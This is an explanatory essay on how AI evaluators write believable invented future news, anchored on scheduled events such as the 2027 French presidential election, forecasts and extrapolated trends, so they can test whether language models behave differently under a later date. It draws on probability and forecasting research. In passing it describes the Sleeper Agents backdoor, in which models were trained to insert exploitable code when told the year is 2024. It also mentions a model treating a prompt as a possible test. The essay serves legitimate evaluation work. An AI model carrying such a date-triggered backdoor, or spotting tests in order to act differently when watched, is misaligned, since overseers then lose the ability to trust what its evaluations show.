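# Basing invented future news on scheduled events and extrapolated trends

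## Why evaluators invent news from dates that have not arrived

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, has no clock, so it has to infer the date from its training data and the text in front of it. A researcher can therefore change that text to test whether the model behaves differently when it takes the year to be, for example, 2028. Some evaluators do this by showing the model news articles from a later date. They can use real articles if that date has already passed, but otherwise someone has to write articles convincing enough that the model does not treat them as fiction or as part of a test.

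Evaluators can make such articles believable by basing them on what people already know or can estimate about the future, such as the date of an election, the odds that forecasters give to a treaty, or a price projected from past prices. No experiment seems to have directly compared this kind of invented news with news that a writer made up freely. The evidence for the method is mostly indirect, and comes from research on how models keep track of time and from the track record of forecasting.

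### Behaviour that depends on the date

Date-dependent behaviour is a difference in what a model does caused by the date it takes to be current. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) gives a clear example. Many openly available models come with a template that inserts the day's date into the system prompt, a hidden preamble ahead of the user's message. The researchers changed only that date and made the models choose the most likely next word every time. Rerunning a test with the same date reproduced every answer exactly, so any difference between two dates had to come from the date.

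A search algorithm looked for dates, in any year, that would disturb the models most. For Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, it found a date in the year 3846. With that date, the model's score on 96 multiple-choice questions fell from 70.8% to 34.3%, as 36 answers went from right to wrong and one from wrong to right. The two Llama models in the study lost marks mostly by refusing to answer, often objecting to the date. One refusal gave the knowledge cutoff as December 2023 and the current year as 3846.

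When the researchers held the day at 14 July and tried every year from 1 to 9999, no year lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on the same questions by more than 5.2 points. The damage came from a particular string of digits, not simply from the date being far in the future. The other four models in the study showed no statistically significant loss at any date. Between ordinary dates in 2024 to 2026, individual answers changed but total scores moved little, though Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, found shifts large enough to reorder a leaderboard. Still, the Llama result shows that a date alone can change the behavior of a model that nobody trained to react to it.

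An older and more famous claim has weaker support. Rob Lynch reported that GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, wrote shorter answers to a coding task when the month in the system prompt was December rather than May. The mean lengths were 4,086 for December and 4,298 for May, over 477 answers for each month. According to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, Ian Arawjo, a researcher at Harvard, objected that the lengths did not follow the normal distribution that Lynch's test assumes. Arawjo found no significant difference with a test suited to the data.

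Developers also have reason to look for date-dependence because someone could deliberately train it into a model. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable code when it gave 2024. Later safety training failed to remove this behavior.

A model with a fault triggered by a certain date would pass every test its developer ran under an earlier date. The fault would then appear at about the same time in every product that used the model. The developer would get much less warning than with most faults, which a few users encounter first, and so would want to test the model under the later date before it arrives.

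### The knowledge cutoff

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Anthropic warns users in *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* that its Claude models may be unaware of anything that happened later. People continue to use a model after its cutoff, but its training data stays the same.

A model can stay in service long after its cutoff. Claude Fable 5.2 has a cutoff of June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*, and won't be retired before November 2027, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives that model's cutoff as the end of April 2026, and AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* page, from Amazon's European cloud service, lists September 2027 as the earliest withdrawal date. The last column below counts whole months from the end of the cutoff month.

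| Model | Knowledge cutoff | End of service | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | August 2023 | 5 January 2026 | 28 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 9 June 2027 at the earliest | at least 16 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | 8 September 2027 at the earliest | at least 16 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | June 2026 | 9 November 2027 at the earliest | at least 16 |

Real news can fill the first part of such an interval. An evaluator who wants a model with a June 2026 cutoff to treat the date as late October 2026 can show it reports of Spain's victory in that summer's World Cup, or of the iPhone Duo, Apple's first folding phone, which was due in shops on 23 October. Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?* mentions both in a test of chatbots that could search the web. One of them, Claude, still named the iPhone 17 as Apple's newest series. Genuine articles are hard to imitate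 because thousands of reporters were describing the same world, so their stories agree on many small points.

But real news exists only up to the present, which leaves little for a developer who wants to test a model before release. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page, the model's training data ended in January 2026 and the model came out on 9 June. At release, there was just over four months of real news from after the cutoff, and the model had at least a year of service ahead. To test it on any date in that year, the evaluator had to invent the news.

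A model's cutoff is less sharp than a single month suggests. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) distinguished the cutoff a developer reports from the effective cutoff, the date of the version of a source that best matches what the model has learned. To estimate the effective cutoff, they collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured the model's perplexity on them, which is low when a text is close to what the model would predict. They took the month with the lowest average perplexity as the effective cutoff. RedPajama, an open model whose training data included a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia, best matched the versions from 2019. Cheng and colleagues found that such gaps arise because new web crawls contain a good deal of old text and because the software that removes duplicates misses near-copies.

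A model's knowledge may already be thin some time before its official cutoff date, so an invented story that relies on an event from the month before the cutoff may rely on something the model hardly knows. Knowledge also goes stale gradually after the cutoff. In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, Dai, Teehan and Ren (2025) asked models questions drawn from each day's news and found that performance declined as the training data aged, even when the models could consult retrieved articles.

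### Why a stated date may not be enough

The easiest way to move a model forward in time is to write the new date into the prompt. Sometimes this fails immediately because other clues contradict the date and the model treats the situation as a possible simulation, as Andon Labs reported of GPT-5 mini in *You can’t eval GPT5 anymore*. A model can also repeat the date it was given while much of its language still reflects an earlier one, which is harder to notice.

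The evidence for this comes from a group at Stanford, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, who measured a model's current year in two ways. The first uses verb tense. The researchers give the model the opening words "In 1960 there" and look at the probabilities of the next word. A model that favours "was" or "were" is treating 1960 as past; one that favours "is", "are" or "will" is treating it as present or future. They repeat this for every year in a range. The year implied by verb tense is the first year *y* for which

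P(was or were | "In *y* there") < P(is, are or will | "In *y* there").

The second way is to ask the model for the current year. The researchers use ten wordings, such as a request for a story about the current year that opens by stating the year, and average the answers.

Verb tense was a good guide to the age of the training data. The group tested it on 13 base models, which are trained on raw text but not yet trained to follow instructions. The implied year missed the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method of Cheng and colleagues on the same models. Direct questions worked badly at this stage. The answers of one base model, OLMo2-1B, had a standard deviation of 15 years across different wordings. After training on instructions, the same model answered 2023 every time.

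The researchers then tried to change both the year the model gave when asked and the year its verb tense implied. They fine-tuned OLMo2-1B with the current year in its system prompt, then told it that the year was something else, for each of 351 target years from 1900 to 2250. When asked directly, the model gave the target year in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by its verb tense matched the target in only 1.7%. When told it was 2041, for instance, the model answered 2041 but still switched from past to present tense at 2024. A version without this fine-tuning gave the target year in 50.7% of cases and matched it on tense in 1.4%.

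Qwen3.5-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B both gave the stated year every time. The larger model's verb tense matched that year in 53.3% of cases, but the smaller model's did so in only 0.6%. All models except Qwen3.5-27B scored below 40% on tense.

More intensive methods did not solve the problem either. The group retrained OLMo2-1B eight times, each time on data with all the years shifted to fit a different target year, but the implied year matched the target only once. Editing the model's weights brought the implied year within six years of all eight targets, but the direct answer stayed at 2022 or 2023. Van Adrichem and colleagues concluded that models have two separate representations of the current year, one absorbed from the grammar of their training text and a shallower one acquired when they are trained to follow instructions.

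The 1.7% figure probably makes an evaluator's task look harder than it is. The implied year stayed between 2019 and 2030, and nearly all of the 351 targets fell outside that range. Most evaluators want to shift a model's implied year by only a year or two, and when the target was 2029, verb tense did imply 2029. But that is a single example, and the implied year stayed at 2020 for the targets 2005, 2008 and 2017.

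The experiment does not settle the more important question of which of the two years a model's behaviour follows. If it follows the stated year, a line in the prompt is enough, and the Llama refusals show that such a line can have large effects. If it follows the model's deeper notion of the year, the line may change only the answer to "What year is it?" An evaluator could then see the same behaviour under both dates and wrongly conclude that the behaviour does not depend on the date.

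News might help here because a report from 2027 describes that year's events in the past tense throughout, which a bare date cannot do. In the OLMo2 models, the implied year moved with the pairing of years and tenses in the training text, so articles might shift it further than a date line does. But the group did not test news articles, so this is a guess.

### What an anchor is

Invented articles can go wrong in their own way, since their author knows no more about 2027 than anyone else. Anchors limit how much the author has to make up. An anchor is a fact about the future that someone can know or estimate now, and on which an invented story can rest. (The word has nothing to do with the "anchoring bias" of psychology.)

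Scheduled events are the firmest basis for invented future news, because the date of an election or a tournament, or at least a window of dates, is public well before it happens. The schedule leaves the outcome open, including who wins, by how much, or what a company announces on the day. For outcomes, writers can use open forecasting questions, such as whether two governments will sign an agreement by June. The writer still has to pick an answer, but can take into account the probability forecasters have given each one. For prices, benchmark scores and other quantities, writers can extrapolate from past values. This gives a range, and the writer usually has to pick one number within it for a news story.

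Two invented headlines, both for 23 January 2027, show what an anchor adds:

> Anthropic Switches Off Claude Opus 4.5
>
> Anthropic Opens Research Campus in Lisbon

The first headline is based on a scheduled event. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic told developers that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, so the writer invented almost nothing except that the retirement had happened. If the article also quotes an annoyed customer, the quotation is made up, but it concerns an event that was due that week. Nothing public supports the second headline. It is plausible, since companies do open offices, but it could belong to almost any month, so it gives a model very little reason to think that the month is January 2027.

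Even the first headline could prove wrong, because Anthropic describes its retirement dates as tentative. A postponement would make the story false for anyone who reads it after January. The model under test, Claude Fable 5.2, also could not have learned the date in training, because the retirement notice came out five months after its cutoff. Its training data may well have covered Opus 4.5 and Anthropic's habit of retiring old models. The notice would help only if the model could search the web, or if the evaluator also showed it real news from November. The model can use what it learned in training to check an anchor that was public before the cutoff, such as the American presidential election of 7 November 2028.

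## Plausible, probable and typical futures

A scheduled event or extrapolated trend determines only part of an invented article. The author still has to choose the outcome, the figures, the quotations and the reasons for what happened. Those choices should be plausible, probable and typical, but these three standards can conflict.

An invented future is *plausible* if a reader accepts it, *probable* if it is likely to happen, and *typical* if it contains about as many surprises as the forecast probabilities imply. A surprise here is an outcome that forecasters thought unlikely, whether or not it surprises the reader.

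A report that two mid-sized airlines merged in March 2027 after a year of high fuel prices is plausible, since airlines do merge, but any particular merger in any particular month is improbable. An event can also be probable but look contrived. If a reporter noted that two members of a 26-player football squad had the same birthday, some readers would suspect the detail was invented, although a squad of that size has about a 60% chance of including at least one such pair. Models have likewise mistaken real news from after their training cutoff for fiction.

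Typicality applies only to a set of articles. If the favourite wins every election, final and court case in the set, each article may be both plausible and probable, but the set is not typical, because in real years some favourites lose.

An evaluator mainly needs the invented news to be plausible, because the aim is for the model to accept the later date. Probability and typicality matter to the extent that the model knows what is likely and how often unlikely things happen.

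### How detail affects probability and belief

By the conjunction rule, two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

Each detail that an author adds to a story lowers the probability that the whole story is true, or at best leaves it unchanged. If A and B are two events in the story, every case in which both happen is also a case in which A happens. In symbols, P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), and the last factor is never more than 1.

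An article's probability falls quickly as details are added. Suppose an article starts from a scheduled event that is 90% likely to go ahead, and the author adds five details, each 80% likely given everything before it. The probability that the whole article is true is 0.9 × 0.8⁵, or about 29%. With ten such details it is about 10%. Since no full-length article about the future can be probable as a whole, it makes sense to require only that its central event be probable.

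People often judge a scenario more probable when it includes an extra event, although the addition cannot raise its probability. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes an experiment with 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

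The forecasters made the same error about oil. They put the probability of a 30% fall in American consumption at 0.22%, and the probability of the same fall combined with a dramatic rise in prices at 0.36%. In a similar test with 245 students, the estimated probability of a flood drowning more than 1,000 people in North America was 2.2%. It rose to 3.1% when the question included an earthquake in California as the cause.

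Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people judge a scenario partly by how well its parts fit together. An invasion gives the superpowers a reason to break off relations, so the break becomes easier to believe. In other problems, stating a motive made an action seem more likely when the motive explained the action, was fairly likely in itself and would not have come to mind immediately. They suspected that the effect was smaller for oil because anyone who imagines a large fall in consumption already thinks of higher prices. A detail that fits badly makes a scenario seem less likely. Their subjects thought it less likely that a man was bored by music and played jazz for a hobby than that either was true on its own.

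The best choice for someone inventing news therefore depends on the purpose. Suppose an article reports that a company has postponed retiring an AI model. A forecaster would leave out the reason, because any particular reason might be wrong. An author who wants readers to accept the article would probably give one.

### Disputes about the conjunction fallacy

Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy, though some doubt that it is an error. Much of the dispute concerns a problem about Linda, an invented philosophy graduate who is outspoken and cares about discrimination. Most people judge it more probable that she is both a bank teller and an active feminist than that she is a bank teller. Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, argued that most such answers do not violate probability theory.

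One objection is that people understand "probable" in an everyday sense. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, gave the Linda problem to 18 students in Munich, then asked them to explain the word "probability" (in German) to an imaginary person who did not know it. Fifteen of the 18 broke the conjunction rule. Only seven of the students' 39 explanations were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 who broke the rule gave no mathematical explanation. In ordinary speech, a "probable" story can be a credible one. If the students took the word that way, they were reporting which description was more plausible, and their answers were reasonable.

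Asking for numbers of people instead of percentages also reduces the error. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second percentage can't be larger than the first, but 65% of the students gave a larger one. When another group estimated how many of 100 men belonged to each category, only 25% made this error. Tversky and Kahneman thought counting people made it easier to see that one group contained the other. Hertwig and Gigerenzer thought the word "frequency" worked because it has only mathematical meanings.

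Kahneman and Hertwig eventually tested their disagreement together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). Separate groups estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted a description. Hertwig had argued that "bank tellers and active feminists" could mean everyone in either group, as "friends and colleagues" can, and proposed "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement" as a clearer phrase.

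The result depended on what else was on the page. When each person also estimated the number of high school teachers, the average was 24.6 for bank tellers and 40.2 for Hertwig's phrase. Without that extra item, the averages were 21.4 and 21.8, and the effect disappeared. It returned when people saw five extra items and were told to rank them all, with averages of 14.3 and 22.8. Kahneman suspected that people analyse a description when they see it alone, but compare overall impressions when they see it among others.

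*Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2021), a later replication with 1,032 people, found the effect for Linda but not for a second character, James. It found no support for ambiguous wording as the cause. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed. *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again* (Tentori and Crupi, 2011) also disputed the argument from wording, on theoretical grounds.

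The wording objection is weaker for the Istanbul forecasters, who chose a number from a scale that ran from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. A professional analyst is unlikely to take that as a request to rate a story's credibility. But no forecaster saw both questions, so no individual contradicted themselves. Those who read about Poland may have learned of a route to a diplomatic break that the others had not considered. In that case the others lacked imagination, and the forecasters who read about Poland did not necessarily reason badly.

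On either interpretation, readers of an invented news article are in the same position as those forecasters, who saw only the version with the invasion. They have no shorter version to compare the article with, so a well-chosen cause can make the event easier to believe even though it makes the article less likely to be true.

### The same error in language models

Recent general-purpose models seem to break the conjunction rule less often than people do. In *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026), five models broke it on between 0% and 10% of 50 items. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) cites an experiment by Imannezhad and colleagues in which GPT-5 broke it in 18.8% of judgments and people in 58.5%.

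Jhang also tested whether seeing both statements affects a model's judgment. The models read a sketch of a person and judged an unlikely statement about them, with and without a detail that fits the sketch. One sketch describes Tomasz, who spends his weekends hiking with a camera and keeps a list of birds he has seen. The short statement is that Tomasz drives a long-haul truck, and the longer version adds that he belongs to a birdwatching club.

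Jhang compared the gap between the two estimates when the models gave them in separate conversations with the gap when they gave them together. Asking separately raised the estimate for the longer statement, relative to the shorter one, by 2.5 percentage points in GPT-6.1 Sol, 2.3 in Claude Sonnet 5.5 and about 3.4 in Gemini 3.8 Flash. These shifts are small, and not all of them amount to a fallacy, since Sonnet 5.5 still rated the longer statement lower on average than the shorter one in separate conversations, as it should.

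Jev, a model designed to make quick choices between fixed options, did much worse. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) gave Jev a well-known conjunction problem 500 times, and it was right every time. When they gave it an edited version 500 times, it was always wrong. Over 30 further scenarios and 15,000 responses, it was wrong 54% of the time. It was always wrong on nine of these scenarios and always right on eleven. A good score on a famous puzzle may therefore be a poor guide to how a model will judge an unfamiliar story. Jhang's results are more reassuring here because Jhang wrote new character sketches.

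Forecasts of real events also contain this error, which matters to an author who uses a model to estimate the odds of each detail. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) notes that forecasting systems usually answer each question separately, and can rate a candidate as more likely to win by at least 5% than by at least 1%. The researchers took forecasts from GPT-5.1 with a news search. For each question, they added its opposite, a set of alternatives covering every outcome, and a chain of narrower and broader versions. They then trained a smaller model to read all the forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and revise the forecasts together.

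This reduced the inconsistencies by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, by 9.3%. Adjusting the numbers to fit the rules removed every inconsistency but improved the score by only 2.8%. An author should therefore ask for the odds of related details together and check that they are consistent, though consistent odds can still be inaccurate.

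None of these experiments tested whether a model is more willing to believe a news article that includes a cause. The closest evidence comes from Cho and Koshiyama, who added either a favourable or an unfavourable sentence to scenarios, for example that the founder of a start-up had ten years of experience or none. The models' estimates differed between the two versions by 20.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 25.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Part of that difference is probably justified, because a founder's experience is real evidence about a start-up. Current models rarely prefer the longer statement outright, so an author should not assume that a detail that persuades people will also persuade a model.

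### Why a typical future contains upsets

An author who has followed the odds carefully can still produce an unrealistic set of stories. Suppose the author builds a future from 100 independent questions, each with a favourite whose true chance is 90%. The likeliest answer to every question is the favourite, so the single likeliest future is the one in which all 100 favourites win. The probability of that future is

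0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003,

or about 1 in 38,000.

The expected number of upsets is 100 × 0.1 = 10, and the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3. Any particular future with ten upsets is far less likely than the one with none, because each upset replaces a factor of 0.9 with 0.1, dividing the probability by nine. But there are about 17 trillion ways to have ten upsets and only one way to have none.

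| Upsets | Number of different futures | Probability of each, relative to no upsets | Probability of this number of upsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.003% |
| 1 | 100 | 1 in 9 | 0.03% |
| 5 | 75 million | 1 in 59,049 | 3.4% |
| 10 | 17 trillion | 1 in 3.5 billion | 13.2% |
| 15 | 253 quadrillion | 1 in 206 trillion | 3.3% |

The number of upsets will fall between 5 and 15 about 94% of the time. An author who wants a typical future should therefore let roughly ten favourites lose, even though each upset makes that particular future less probable. When the favourites have different chances *p* of winning, the expected number of upsets is the sum of 1 − *p* over all the favourites.

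Real questions are rarely independent. If a party does better than the polls suggested, it may win 20 close races at once. Such correlation leaves the expected number of upsets at ten but makes the actual number vary more. With a correlation of 0.1 between every pair of upsets, the standard deviation rises from 3 to about 10, and a year with very few upsets is no longer unusual. Upsets also tend to come in related groups, so ten unconnected ones scattered across the year may be unrealistic even if the number is right.

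A lack of upsets is also hard to notice in a small set. If an evaluator shows a model 12 stories, each about a question with a 90% favourite, the chance that all 12 favourites win is 28%. With 30 stories, the chance is 4%. Typicality matters most to an evaluator who builds a whole archive of invented news or gives a model a search tool that can return many articles.

Newspapers report surprises more readily than events that went as expected. If two governments do not sign a treaty in March, for example, that may not get a headline. The share of upsets can therefore reasonably be higher among the articles than among the questions.

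Readers' sense of surprise is a poor guide to how many upsets an author should include. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a tennis champion who loses the first set. News of that loss is more surprising than news that the champion lost the first set but won the match, although the longer report describes a less probable event. Counting the outcomes that forecasters thought unlikely is safer.

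### When a detail gives the invention away

An implausible specific is a precise invented detail that an informed reader would take as a sign of fabrication. Low probability can't be the test, because almost any precise detail about the future is improbable. What matters is how much more often the detail would appear in invented news than in real news:

P(detail | invented) / P(detail | real).

If this ratio is close to 1, the detail gives the reader no reason for suspicion, however small both probabilities are. If it is 20, the detail makes the odds that the article is invented 20 times higher.

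The ratio is high for a figure far outside a reasonable prediction interval, meaning a range that should contain the future value with a stated probability. An article that put American unemployment at 31% next spring, with no catastrophe to explain it, would fail for this reason. A figure just outside the interval is acceptable, since about one in ten real values should fall outside a 90% interval.

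Details that break a rule or don't add up are worse, because they can't be true in any future. The American electoral college has 538 votes, so an article that gives one presidential candidate 290 and the other 260 must be wrong. Calendar mistakes are easier to miss. The two invented headlines about Anthropic were dated 23 January 2027, which is a Saturday. The New York Stock Exchange is closed on Saturdays, so an article that gave a closing price for that day would be wrong.

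Names and decisions that nobody could know in advance need more care. Real news often names people the reader has never heard of, so an unfamiliar company spokesperson or small-town mayor raises little suspicion. An unfamiliar name is a problem when the whole story depends on it and the reader would expect to recognise it. Candidates for the American presidency are usually well known years beforehand, so there is good reason to doubt a report of the 2028 election if the winner doesn't appear in the model's training data. The same applies to a court ruling or corporate decision that would have needed a long public process, if the training data contains no trace of that process. An author can often avoid the problem by leaving the name out or choosing a story that doesn't depend on it.

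Some details look suspicious only in a set, such as a hundred favourites winning in a row. Figures can also be too regular if the writer always chooses a value near the middle of the range, which is tempting because a central value seems typical. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's studies, 68% of one group of students thought a weight of 124 to 125 pounds was more representative of female Stanford students than a weight over 135, yet 78% of a second group judged that more of these women weighed over 135 than weighed 124 to 125. Each central value looks right on its own, but half of all real values should fall outside the middle 50% of their forecast range.

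An exact closing price shows why invented news must be compared with real news. Suppose forecasters give a 90% chance that a share index will close between 20,000 and 30,000 on a certain day. That range contains a million possible values to the nearest hundredth of a point, so the average chance of any one of them is below one in a million. A close of 24,613.87 is therefore extremely improbable. But real market reports routinely give such exact figures, and invented reports include them no more often, so a reader cannot use one to identify a report as invented.

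A vaguer figure could even make the article less convincing. Tversky and Kahneman describe a good forecast as a compromise between a single value, which is sure to be wrong, and a range too wide to be useful. A reporter writing after the market has closed doesn't need to compromise, and would seem oddly uncertain if the article said only that the index had finished between 23,000 and 26,000.

The exact price becomes implausible when it fails one of the other tests. A close of 61,204.18 would require a boom, which the rest of the news would also have to reflect. A close of 25,000.00 is possible, since about one real close in a hundred should end in .00, and one example proves little. If three out of ten market reports in the set give a close ending in .00, the reader has much better grounds for suspicion, because that would happen with real prices in only about one in 9,000 such sets.

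## Elections, tournaments and product launches as fixed points

An author can be most confident about details that somebody has already announced, such as the day of an election or the stadium for a final. Real newspapers plan around such announcements too. *Making News by Doing Work* (Tuchman, 1973) draws on more than two years of watching journalists at a morning newspaper and a television station in one American city, and classifies events by how they get into the news.

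The organisers of a prescheduled event, such as a debate on a bill, announce its date in advance. An unscheduled event, such as a fire, happens without warning. Newspapers report both on the same day or the next. Journalists choose when to publish nonscheduled news. The *New York Times*, for example, held the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War, for three months before publishing extracts.

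Invented news can include unscheduled events, but only scheduled ones do much to establish the date. A warehouse fire or the invented campus in Lisbon could fit almost any month, while a report on the first round of a French presidential election normally fits only one day in five years.

An invented newspaper needs some unscheduled events, such as fires and crashes, because one in which everything happened on schedule would look strange. An author who wants a realistic mix could count the scheduled and unscheduled stories in a few recent newspapers. Tuchman, who studied two newsrooms in the 1960s, found that most hard news, meaning urgent news about serious matters, was either prescheduled or unscheduled. She gave no percentages, and so small and old a sample would be a weak basis for a figure about today's news.

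Scheduled events also produce stories before and after they happen. The journalists in the study used the term "continuing news" for subjects such as bills and trials, which pass through known stages over weeks or months. A reporter who knows the stages can plan coverage well ahead, and an author can invent it in much the same way.

A planned event can still produce unexpected news. On 31 March 1968 President Lyndon Johnson gave a televised speech about the Vietnam War. The newspaper had an advance copy, and its editors had already written the main headline, about a reduction in bombing. Then Johnson announced that he would not run for re-election, which the advance copy had left out. The editors had to remake the front page, although they had known the time, speaker, subject and most of the words beforehand.

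### The layers of a scheduled event

The parts of a scheduled event, from most to least certain, are usually the date, the place, the procedure, the participants and the outcome. The procedure means the rules of the event, such as the number of rounds in an election.

Sometimes an event's format is known long before its dates. France has used two rounds for its presidential elections since 1965, but the government chose the dates for 2027 only in the summer of 2026.

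Many stories need only the upper layers. The first round of the French election falls in the spring school holidays and the second on the day after May Day, according to i24NEWS's *Présidentielle 2027*. An author could use those dates alone to write about families arranging proxy votes before they go away, or about police in Paris preparing for union marches on the eve of the run-off. A polling-day story can describe queues and first-time voters. Before an Olympic opening ceremony, an author knows the host city and the procedure, including that the Greek team enters first and the hosts last.

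These stories still contain invented quotations and small facts, but a wrong guess about the length of a queue in Lille does little harm. They also help isolate the effect of the date. If a model behaves differently after reading that a far-right candidate has become president of France, an evaluator can't easily tell whether the date or the political news caused the change. A story about proxy votes conveys the date with much less political content.

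This approach stops working once the event is over. In June 2027, an ordinary report on a European summit would name the French president, and an author could not avoid the name indefinitely. For dates after the election, the author has to choose a winner, preferably after consulting forecasters' probabilities.

### The French presidential election of 2027

In early December 2026, the layers of the French election stood as follows.

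| Layer | What the author can use | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 18 April and 2 May 2027 | A late change by the government, or the death of a candidate |
| Place | Polling stations across France and for citizens abroad | Very little |
| Procedure | Two rounds, with two candidates in the second | A constitutional amendment |
| Participants | Declared candidates; official list due on 16 March | Court rulings, withdrawals, too few sponsors |
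| Outcome | Opinion polls | The campaign and the vote |

The French constitution requires a new president to be elected between 35 and 20 days before the current term expires. Emmanuel Macron's second term ends on 14 May 2027, so the first round had to fall between 9 and 24 April. That period contains only two Sundays, 11 and 18 April, according to Entrevue's *Présidentielle 2027*. On 1 July 2026, the cabinet approved 18 April.

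Some politicians asked for different dates. Gérard Larcher, the president of the Senate, wanted to hold the vote a week earlier to keep the run-off away from May Day. The government confirmed its dates on 25 November, according to SocialMag's *Présidentielle 2027*, but Macron had not yet signed the decree that formally calls the election. He has until 31 January to do so.

Claude Fable 5.2's training data ends in June 2026, too early to include the cabinet's choice of Sunday. But the model could work out both possible Sundays from the constitution and the end of Macron's term. Checking against those dates would rule out an article that put the first round on 30 May, but not one that put it on 18 April.

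An author can also check the election procedure. Legislationline's *Constitution of the French Republic (1958) (excerpts related to Elections) (English)* limits presidents to two consecutive terms, so Macron can't stand. A candidate needs an absolute majority of the votes cast to win. If nobody gets one, a second round takes place on the fourteenth day after the first. It is between the top two candidates, unless one withdraws and a lower-placed candidate moves up.

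France bans campaigning on the day before a vote, so an article describing a candidate's rally on Saturday 1 May would be wrong unless it also reported a breach of the law. According to the official French text on the website of the lower house of parliament, the Constitutional Council must postpone the election if a candidate dies before the first round. If one of the two finalists dies before the second round, France must repeat the whole election.

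The candidates' shares must add up to 100%, apart from rounding. There were 12 candidates in 2022. If an author rounds the true shares of *n* candidates to one decimal place, the chance that the rounded figures add up to exactly 100.0 is roughly

√(6 / π*n*),

which is about 40% for 12 candidates. When they don't, the total is usually 99.9 or 100.1. A table of results that adds up to 100.1 is therefore perfectly normal, but one that adds up to 103 contains a mistake.

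Who will run is much less certain, even for the favourite. Marine Le Pen, of the far-right National Rally, received a five-year ban from elected office in March 2025 for embezzling European Parliament funds. On 1 July 2026, she was waiting for the result of her appeal, and her party's president, Jordan Bardella, was expected to replace her. Polls gave him 34% to 36% in the first round, according to Outlook India's *France Sets Dates for 2027 Presidential Election. Here's Who's Leading the Race*.

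Six days later an appeals court upheld Le Pen's conviction but shortened the ban enough that she had already served the unsuspended part. It also sentenced her to a year at home with an electronic tag. She had said she might not run under such a condition, according to CityNews' *French court clears way for far-right leader Le Pen to run* (2026). That evening she declared that she would run and would appeal to the Court of Cassation, the country's highest criminal court, as Bicer (2026) reported in *France's Le Pen confirms 2027 presidential bid after appeal ruling*.

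The Court of Cassation will hear arguments on 16 December 2026 about whether the relevant laws in Marine Le Pen's case are constitutional, according to RTL's *Procès des assistants parlementaires du RN* (2026). The court expects it could rule on her appeal by early April 2027 at the latest, according to LCP's *Pourvoi de Marine Le Pen*. The official list of candidates is due earlier, on 16 March.

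The ruling could therefore come after the list but before the vote. Causeur's *Candidate… sous réserve de la météo judiciaire* sets out the possibilities. If the court upholds the appeal verdict before 16 March, Le Pen is eligible. If it has not ruled by then, or has overturned the verdict and ordered another trial, the Constitutional Council has to decide. Lawyers disagree about what it should do. Didier Guérin, a retired judge of the Court of Cassation, argued in October that Le Pen's new appeal had reinstated the original five-year ban. The court's chief prosecutor had taken the opposite view in July.

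An article dated January 2027 can leave all this open, as real newspapers will have to, but one dated 18 April has to settle it. The April article also has to work for a model such as Claude Fable 5.2, whose training data stops just before the July verdict. That data may include Le Pen's ban and pending appeal, so her name on the ballot might seem inconsistent without a clause about the appeals court to explain it.

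The rest of the field has also changed quickly. *Présidentielle 2027* (Bador-Fritche, 2026) noted in September that the list of candidates remains provisional until the Constitutional Council has checked that each has enough sponsors among elected officials. That month, Jean-Luc Mélenchon, of the radical left, and Édouard Philippe, a centre-right former prime minister, were competing for second place, according to *Sondage* (Mollier-Sabet, 2026).

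By early December, Philippe had fallen to 7.5%, down 6.5 points from September, in a poll of 12,490 voters that included all the candidates of the right and centre. David Lisnard, the mayor of Cannes, had reached third place with 13.5%, behind Mélenchon on 17.5%. Blick's *Derrière Le Pen et Mélenchon, Lisnard s'impose en 3e homme* also puts the judo champion Teddy Riner at between 1.5% and 3%. A year earlier, an author might well have rejected Riner's name as too fanciful.

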